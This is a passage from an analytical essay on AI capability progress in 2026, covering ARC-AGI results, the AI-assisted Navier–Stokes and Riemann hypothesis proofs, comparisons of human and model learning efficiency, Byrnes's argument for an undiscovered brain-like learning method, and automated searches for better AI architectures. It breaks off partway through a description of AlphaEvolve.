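Language models have since scored far higher than the tiny networks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% in 2025. Three other teams passed 85%. Small networks improved too, and one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

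Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. These are the best results at each point in 2026 without special software from the model's developer:

| Month | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Under 1% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% |

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software, but 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will look much less intelligent than it is, so part of the rise in scores may come from software that preserves this reasoning.

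*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which uses a 176-billion-parameter language model compressed to run on the contest's limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples and pass them to another copy for revision. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices, none of them decisive on its own. That supports Hanson's view of innovation, although every part of the system depends on a language model built on the large ideas of the previous decade.

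### Answers to the four questions

The two-level design improved ability slightly at most, and it used more computation. Revision during training is a better candidate for a qualitative improvement, because it made the network learn more from the same puzzles and answer better in a single pass. But it also required more computation, and Vakde's ordinary transformer did just as well without it. The evidence for recursion is stronger on Sudoku, where TRM solved 87% of the puzzles and HRM solved 62% at about the same depth.

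These gains were large on the puzzles, but they weren't general. Sudoku, mazes and ARC each needed a separately trained network, and the version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. A conventional program can solve every Sudoku and maze, so high scores on those two are weak evidence of intelligence.

TRM is simple enough that its training procedure fits in about 30 lines of code. Like AlphaGo Zero and the transformer, TRM came partly from removing pieces of an earlier system.

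TRM also took little search to find. It appeared four months after HRM, in a paper with one author, who lists five other ideas that failed. Each Sudoku experiment needed one GPU for less than 36 hours. The main ingredients were older, since the Universal Transformer of 2018 already ran a transformer in a loop and let the network control when the loop stopped. Reaching 91% on ARC-AGI-2 took a much larger effort. The two 2026 contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, on top of the work that had gone into the language models.

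## The AI-found proofs of 2026: better reasoning or more of it?

In May 2026, language models solved their first fairly famous open problem in mathematics, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. In November, they proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem of all. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the two announcements came exactly six months apart.

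Models like these have trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, and companies can run thousands of copies of them. The proofs might therefore come from more knowledge, more copies and more time to think, with no improvement in the reasoning itself. Or existing designs might begin to reason in a new way once they are large enough and have trained for long enough.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

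The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. A million-dollar prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is roughly 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent.

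It is unclear how much people contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already working on a rival proof. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a strategy that people had helped to choose. The announcement set off a debate about credit. Buckmaster said, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

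On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, produced with a great deal of help from AI. They proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post from the same day, the mathematician Terence Tao describes the strategy and writes that the proof follows "one of the expected paths".

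That path is to look for a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Under these equations, a half-size copy of a flow moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle lasts one second, the next lasts a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many cycles then fit into one and a third seconds, and the speed doubles with each cycle. A computer first finds a flow that almost repeats in this way, and a proof then shows that an exact one exists nearby. Mathematicians already knew to look for such a flow, but nobody had managed to construct one.

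### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) describes it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what it would be if each number *x* had a 1 in ln(*x*) chance of being prime, or about 1 in 14 near a million. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*.

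Mathematicians usually state this using the zeta function, a formula whose zeros control the error. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. AI had already proved in October that they lie within 3/8 of it. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. If we ignore smaller factors, the October result limits the error in estimating that number to around 10<sup>21</sup>, and the full hypothesis to around 10<sup>12</sup>.

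According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the October result was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on a single day. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalised version that covers the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

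1. Certain sums over the primes stay below a ceiling throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that ceiling.
3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so if there are none to the right of the line there are none to the left.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. All the difficulty is in the first, where Alpöge says Claude took the lead.

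### Where Claude took the lead

The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians usually create and detect repeated zeros by differentiating. But nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious equivalent for primes.

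One of the arguments in OpenAI's October release looked to Alpöge like Stepanov's method without the repeats. He and Claude then worked on a toy version of the problem, where they found a substitute for the repeats in the theta lift, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could stand in for one repeat, so they considered chaining lifts. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces extracts in which Alpöge says this one line will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

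Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he had little mastery of the theory needed for the later stages. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days.

So a person chose the problem, saw the promise of another company's argument and picked the analogy to pursue. Häggström's phrase "judicious and patient prompting" understates this contribution. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on the blog Persiflage (2026), a number theorist can't tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much better models and more computation, but suspects some of both.

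Claude had needed less help with a smaller result. An August paper about the zeros of the zeta function lists Claude as its author, and a note in Claude (2026) credits it with both the argument and the checking. One person at Anthropic posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two others, including Alpöge, studied the result and put it in context.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code is 17.4 million lines long, about seven times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and checked the logic with two separate programs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that neither program found an error.

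Most of the proof's length was avoidable, although a proof that long looks like brute force. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest built tools for it, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried deleting code that the result never used, but found this would save only about 8%.

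Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, also made with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, 229 times fewer than the original. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the original's final argument took about 1.1 million, so the entire compact edition, including its tools, is 15 times shorter than that argument alone.

A proof that worked through millions of unrelated cases couldn't have shrunk this much. Alpöge had also made the original long partly for fun. He first mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

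Shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand, and the edition that Sernau's group wrote for human readers has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three companies' AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality about primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists two shorter accounts that followed within days, including one of 73 pages that states which steps it accepts without proof. It also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

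Tao expects this situation to become common. He argues in a lecture McBurnett quotes that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, including checking and explaining them. He thinks the most valuable part comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

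The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By this definition, AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the definition matters little for judging how well Claude reasons. Finding 76,000 lines, or 17 million, that lead without a gap from accepted axioms to the hypothesis was extremely hard.

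### The case that the ideas are old

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, opened an online discussion in September 2026 by arguing that every AI result in mathematics so far, including the forced Navier–Stokes proof, was "conceptually stale". He thought the models had combined known pieces by known methods, in laborious but predictable ways. He saw nothing like move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which human experts would hardly have considered.

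Ruthenis considers the reply that a new concept is just a very large number of ordinary steps. He finds it plausible in principle, but points out that a new insight can be small. If models produced new concepts simply by doing more of the same, they should have had some small insights before they managed anything as big as Navier–Stokes. Instead the huge result came first. (Another participant remembered mathematicians crediting AI proofs of some Erdős problems with small insights, but had no example to hand.)

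Steven Byrnes, who thinks a much better learning method than today's is probably still undiscovered, offered a test in the same discussion. When mathematicians enter a new field, they spend weeks or months confused and come out with new ways to think. Great work puts other people, even experts, through the same process. Learning the name of Uzbekistan's energy minister doesn't, because it fits into what you already know. Byrnes thought AI mathematics had been more like learning the minister's name, since people with the right background could see at once what the model had done, except when a company hid the model's reasoning or the explanation was bad.

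### What the November proofs add

The unforced Navier–Stokes proof supports Ruthenis's view. It is a better result than September's, but Tao could state its strategy in a sentence, and experts had expected something like it.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. It takes effort to understand, but it falls under Byrnes's exception because the explanation is terrible. Number theorists might struggle with it because it contains a new concept, or because Alpöge released millions of lines of code with almost no comments. Alpöge's own account is better evidence than the difficulty of understanding the proof. Ruthenis had described predictable assembly, but Claude's chain of lifts astonished Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since his student days. Still, he is an Anthropic employee describing his own discovery, so the reaction of outside experts will count for more.

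According to Williams, Tao said in March that he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before. The neuroscientist Tony Zador concludes that there is no sign of a new type of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares the approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. On this view, AI can also search more widely, because it knows the literature of every field.

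Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. But he sorted the steps automatically, by the names of files and results, and used the original 17-million-line version of the proof. Most of that version was tools, so these figures may mainly reflect how much background Claude had to write out. The same measurement on the 76,000-line version would be more informative.

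A link between Stepanov's method and long chains of theta lifts could still be the new connection that Tao had in mind. If so, combining known methods differs less from having a new idea than Ruthenis suggests. The mathematician Kit Yates takes a more generous view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), suggesting that this could be mathematics' move 37.

### Could enough search be what new ideas are made of?

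Persiflage borrows an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. (Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this made him sound too passive.)

The image also makes the search sound too easy. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> possible lines of 100 characters. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had tried one random line every second for 88 hours, they would have tried about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup>. Only excellent judgment about which lines to try could find a proof in so few attempts. As with the planner that could discard most of its options, speed explains very little of the success. We don't know how much of the judgment came from human mathematics in the training text and how much the models developed through practice.

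One participant in Ruthenis's discussion called the barrier between incremental and conceptual discoveries "paper-thin". When a mathematician proves something useful, it becomes part of how they think, and they build the next result on it. After enough of these steps, other people call the outcome a new concept. A language model can also build on its results while it works, but it absorbs them fully only when its developer trains it again. On this view, models form new concepts the same way people do, but the delay between training runs holds them back.

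The history of the Riemann proof fits this fairly well. An argument from OpenAI's models became the starting point for Claude's within six weeks. But a person noticed the argument and brought it to Claude, and that may have been the step that required insight.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

If the Riemann proof contains a new concept, other people should be able to use it elsewhere. There has been one quick case of this. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to a still more general form of the hypothesis, for whole families of number systems, although its result depends on three published theorems that it hasn't checked in Lean. Alpöge had predicted an extension of this kind, so it is better evidence that the method is robust than that it is a new way of thinking. The evidence for a new concept would be much stronger if mathematicians began to use chains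 of lifts on problems unrelated to zeta functions.

Byrnes's test will also become easier to apply as the explanations improve. If specialists can read a clear 50-page version in an afternoon, the ideas were mostly familiar, but if they need months, they are probably learning something new.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a more direct experiment. A developer would remove everything about one deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training text, then give the trained model a single textbook on the subject and research problems that a good graduate student could handle. A model that succeeded would have learned new concepts from little experience, which is much closer to basic intelligence than recalling a large literature. The participant expected today's models to fail. Few organisations can afford the experiment because it requires training a large model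 from scratch.

### Answers to the four questions

We can't tell from these proofs whether ability would have risen if knowledge and computation had stayed the same, because the companies improved their models, ran more copies and gave them more time, all within a few months. To separate these causes, someone would have to give an older model the same problem, the same human guidance and far more computation. If it also found the proof, the newer model's advantage would mainly be that it needs less computation.

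The gain was much larger than people who follow the subject had expected. A week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in about 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's estimate of the chance of a proof within 40 days was 0.05%. The gain also extended across mathematics, from fluids to prime numbers. Williams warns that it may not reach far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible partly because Lean gives the models a reliable check on every step of a proof, and most other work has no such check. Aaronson notes that several AI results have needed retraction, but so far none that had a Lean certificate.

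Nobody can yet say whether the central idea of the Riemann proof is simple. Its route can be summarised in three sentences, and its code shrank 229-fold in five days, so the proof will probably get simpler still. The Navier–Stokes strategy was already simple, but it was difficult to carry out.

The search for the forced Navier–Stokes proof took only 88 hours, and the search for the Riemann hypothesis proof took 41 days. But both started from everything mathematicians had published, including 167 years of work on Riemann's question, and from models that had taken years to develop. The Riemann search also started from Alpöge's choice of where to look, and nobody knows how long Claude would have needed without it.

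## The human brain as proof that a better learning method exists

Human mathematicians learn their subject from far less text than the models behind the proofs of 2026 did. They also keep learning as they work, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Brains are physical machines, so a learning method with these advantages must exist. But we can't infer from this whether the method is simple, or how hard it would be for AI researchers to find.

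### A person and a language model compared

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) lists another open model that trained on 40 trillion. Patel thinks the leading companies may use hundreds of trillions. A model therefore gets roughly 70,000 to a million times as much text as a person.

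The gap in computation is smaller and much less certain. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* puts a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would have cost about $200,000 to rent in 2025. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith found that most methods of estimating the brain's speed gave between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, or between 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 18 years. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

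A human brain runs on about 25 watts, based on Herculano-Houzel's figure of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, while just one of the GPUs that DeepSeek used can draw 700 watts.

| | Person by age 18 | DeepSeek's base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 200 million | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Computation (FLOP) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, very uncertain | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11 |
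| Energy | 4 megawatt-hours | 1,900 megawatt-hours, GPUs only | about 480 |

If these figures are right, a brain does about 7,000 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek's training did per token. The brain's clearest advantage is that it needs little data, but it may have to do more computation per word to achieve this.

### Is the comparison fair?

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn what words mean. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* estimates that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, but that the second eye adds only a fifth to the information from the first. By the age of 12, a child has received around 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits through the eyes. The model's 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, at 4 bits a token, so the child has had about 15 times as much data.

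But people born blind receive almost none of this data and are about as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes makes this point in reply to the essay and adds that it also applies to deafblind people. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the difference.

Evolution may have done some of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 million megabytes at one byte per parameter, so the genome can't contain anything like a trained model. Patel thinks that evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

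Prior knowledge clearly matters when people learn a task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game, and the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Language models also learn faster once they know a lot, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. Patel replies that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill.

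Brains are also larger than models, with 100 trillion or more connections, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 trillion parameters in the largest models. A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss, but the reduction has a limit. In the formula for loss used earlier, *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> shrinks as the model grows and *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup> shrinks as it trains on more text. In DeepMind's Chinchilla research, β was 0.28. When a developer divides computation between size and text in the best way, the first term is about 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large model would have no first term, so its second term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would need 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5, times less text. Even with that reduction, DeepSeek's model would have almost 9,000 times as much text as a person. The formula describes ordinary training, though, and a different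 method could have a different limit.

In his own comparison, Byrnes tries to hold experience fixed. He says that even after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, no existing general learning program could learn to drive a car in 30 hours, as a teenager can. The essay agrees that a few ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still hundreds of times more than 30 hours.

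### Training with little data

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the architecture or the training method. Many entrants ordered the text like a school curriculum, but this wasn't among the most effective approaches. The models also didn't reliably learn new tasks from examples in their instructions. Earlier research had found that the parts of a network needed for this develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which keeps the same limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

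BabyLM allowed only ten passes through the text in 2025, because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times. Other researchers have asked how much a model can learn from a small text with almost unlimited computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that ordinary training gains little after about four passes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) got further by discouraging the network from memorising and by averaging the predictions of several networks. It estimates that its standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well.

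*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. After every two passes, the researchers saved a copy, then increased the size of the training steps again to move the network to a different solution. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. At the end, they combined the copies, giving more weight to the most useful ones. After 960 passes, the combination was as good as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text. For a network of the same size, one pass over that much text would take about 1/74 of the computation.

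Those 960 passes come to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly 300 times less than the estimate for a human lifetime. So even this experiment used less computation than a person might on a similar amount of language. The $200,000 cost is small for an AI company. The main obstacle is finding a way to benefit from that much computation on so little text, because the gains from each method have shrunk as the number of passes rose.

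Some methods reduce the data needed for training without requiring extra computation. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a transformer on changing grid patterns before training it on text. A different random rule produced each pattern, so the network had to learn to work out rules. It then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. About 160 million tokens of patterns helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The network learned no facts about the world from the patterns, so this looks like a small improvement in its ability to learn.

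Another approach is to have a program learn to predict what will happen and use its predictions to plan. EfficientZero V2 (2024), which does this in Atari games, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games after about two hours of play. But on *Private Eye*, where players have to explore for a long time before they earn much, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern instead proposes training extremely large networks in very large steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset.

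### Learning after deployment

A language model can keep notes and use anything in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), but neither changes its parameters. In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes called this a basic weakness. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He doubts that they would keep inventing things and building on them, as people did in going from stone tools to a global economy.

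Byrnes accepted that a model might come up with a new mathematical concept. But he didn't think it could spend months getting used to the concept and then build others on top of it, because most of a model's knowledge is in its parameters. He also said language models could do more than he would have guessed. He withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", since they may keep improving at some things without ever matching people at others.

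Byrnes expects that a model trained on its own work would learn its mistakes along with everything else, become more confident in them and make further mistakes as a result. This is less of a problem where something outside the model can check the work. The proof checker Lean can reject a false proof, and experiments can refute a false theory, though more slowly. Developers could also collect a week's experience from a million copies of a model and use the best of it to train the next one, much as one generation of people teaches another. If they did this often enough, it might matter little that no single copy learns for long.

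Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that notes and files let models do more than Byrnes expected. The work lasted 41 days and produced far more Lean code than a context window could hold. But Alpöge guided it, so it doesn't show that models could continue for years by themselves.

### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the brain to argue that AI researchers have missed something important:

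1. The cortex is a more or less uniform learning system. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers, and it starts out random, so it has to learn almost everything it knows.
2. The plan for the whole brain fits into a small genome, so the learning method can't be very complicated.
3. This one design, which changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, learned farming, physics and how to build rockets. Evolution couldn't have prepared it for these in particular, so the method must be general.
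4. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no program based on them can do what a cortex does. The method is therefore still undiscovered.

He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

Byrnes guesses that a system with this core could learn to match an adult human on a single gaming GPU. He expects training to take 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022, which would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if he means GPT-4. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do that in 23 days, but they would need almost a year to do as much computation as the commenter estimates for a human lifetime.

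He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Researchers could then quickly make it larger and faster, and run many copies. In 2025 he guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

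### Testing the steps

There is good evidence that the cortex is flexible. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part learned to see. Some blind people who find their way by echoes process those echoes in "visual" cortex. But the ferrets' rewired cortex didn't see as well as normal visual cortex, and the same regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, so the genome must determine some of the layout.

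The cortex also depends on other parts of the brain, including those that determine what feels rewarding. Evolution may have put a lot of useful information in those parts. DeepMind's program Agent57, for example, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari test, partly because it earned rewards for finding anything new. But Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain much of the difference between brains and language models.

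The genome is small compared with a trained model but large compared with a learning algorithm. If only 1% of it describes how the brain learns, that is still 7.5 megabytes, enough for a computer program of more than 100,000 lines. The training procedure for the Tiny Recursive Model is about 30 lines long. The genome's small size therefore doesn't rule out one commenter's suggestion that the brain's method might combine 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover.

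The third step holds up well, although people needed culture as well as brains to invent physics. A child born into any society can learn farming or physics with the same brain, so the learning method is extremely general.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Another commenter points out that several rival architectures, including Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer. This may mean that most progress comes from scale, and that the cortex has no special method either. The commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". But all these architectures learn the same way, by adjusting their parameters little by little to predict text better, so their similar results are little evidence about methods that learn differently.

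Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have a simple answer even though nobody had found it. Claude has since helped to prove it, so language models might also help find a new learning method, although Byrnes expected them to be no more than a convenient tool.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that a better method exists. Evolution's search for it took about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, more than a million times what Grok 4 took to train, if we count 2.4 to 24 billion lifetimes since the split from chimpanzees at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each. Brains had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before the split. Researchers should need far fewer trials, partly because they can study a finished brain, but the brain's existence doesn't show how much of the search they can skip.

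### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt mainly disputes what Byrnes expects to happen after the discovery. He thinks early versions of a new method might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. That would be about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, so only large companies could afford it. He expects someone to automate much of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

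Evolution gives this some support. Each step had to survive selection, so partial versions of the brain's method must have worked to some extent. Another commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but that someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that worse versions will come first, but he doesn't expect them to do anything that language models can't already do, so most people wouldn't notice them.

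That could make the new method's arrival a surprise, but it doesn't explain why so little work would remain. AlphaGo Zero's method was simple and already produced superhuman play, yet KataGo later cut the computation needed by a factor of 50. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they rely on data and computation, and that this wouldn't apply to a brain-like system. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because KataGo learned from its own games rather than human text. An estimate of 30 person-years seems low, and an estimate of zero would require the first working version to be almost perfect.

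*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* also rejects the estimate of one gaming GPU, and estimates that at least 1,000 times as much computation is needed. Its main reason is that most known ways to learn from less data use more computation on each example. Byrnes answers that his estimate rests mostly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, which nobody can yet measure. Carlsmith's range is wide enough that either could be right about the brain's total.

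### Answers to the four questions

People learn much more than BabyLM models do from a similar number of words, but they probably use far more computation and may start with useful knowledge from evolution. Nobody has yet compared the two with data, computation and starting knowledge all held equal. The results with blind people and Byrnes's driving example suggest that part of the difference comes from the learning method.

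The brain uses data thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more efficiently than a language model, depending on the model and how much we allow for the brain's size. In computation, Carlsmith's range means the brain could be anywhere from about 550 times more efficient than DeepSeek's training to about 18 times less efficient. These ratios also don't adjust for differences in what the two learn, and a language model learns far more facts than any person. The brain's method is at least as general as any in AI, since people can use it to learn almost any job.

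Nobody knows how simple the brain's learning method is. The genome sets an upper limit on the method's complexity, but the method could still be anything from a page of mathematics to a very long program.

Evolution found the brain's learning method only after an immense search, and researchers are still looking for it. By Byrnes's count, neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works, but they still don't agree on what the layers of the cortex do.

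## AI systems searching for better AI

AI systems can now do some of the searching for a learning method as good as the brain's. They can propose a design, write the code, test it and use the result to choose the next design. If better methods are hard to find mainly because each attempt takes a lot of human work, automation should help researchers find many more of them. It will help much less if the main obstacle is the expense of testing ideas, or if the systems only try designs people already know.

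### When random search did nearly as well

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others. They trained each design to recognise small photographs and used its accuracy to calculate a reward for the first network. After 12,800 designs, trained on up to 800 GPUs, the search reached an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable network designed by people.

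Later searches used far less computing power, but few researchers checked whether the search method itself helped. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tried random designs from a popular set and kept the best. Their networks misclassified an average of 2.85% of the same photographs, against 2.76% for DARTS, a leading search method. On a language test, the random method did slightly better than DARTS.

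People had limited these searches to combinations of parts that already worked well, so almost any choice was good and there was little left to find. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues removed most of the limits with AutoML-Zero, a program that built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. A search this wide spends most of its effort on programs that don't work at all. AutoML-Zero arrived at small neural networks that learn by tracing errors back through their layers, a method researchers had been using since the 1980s.

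The best result of this period came in 2021, when David So and colleagues at Google searched for better transformers by altering the low-level code that defines them. Two changes produced most of the improvement, and one of them simply squares the output of the activation function in each layer. The team reported that the new design, Primer, needed a quarter as much training compute as a standard transformer at 500 million parameters, and that its advantage grew with scale. Nvidia later used the squaring in some of its models, but most developers never adopted Primer.

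### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random alterations with suggestions from a language model:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that can score any version.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model.
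3. The language model suggests changes to the code.
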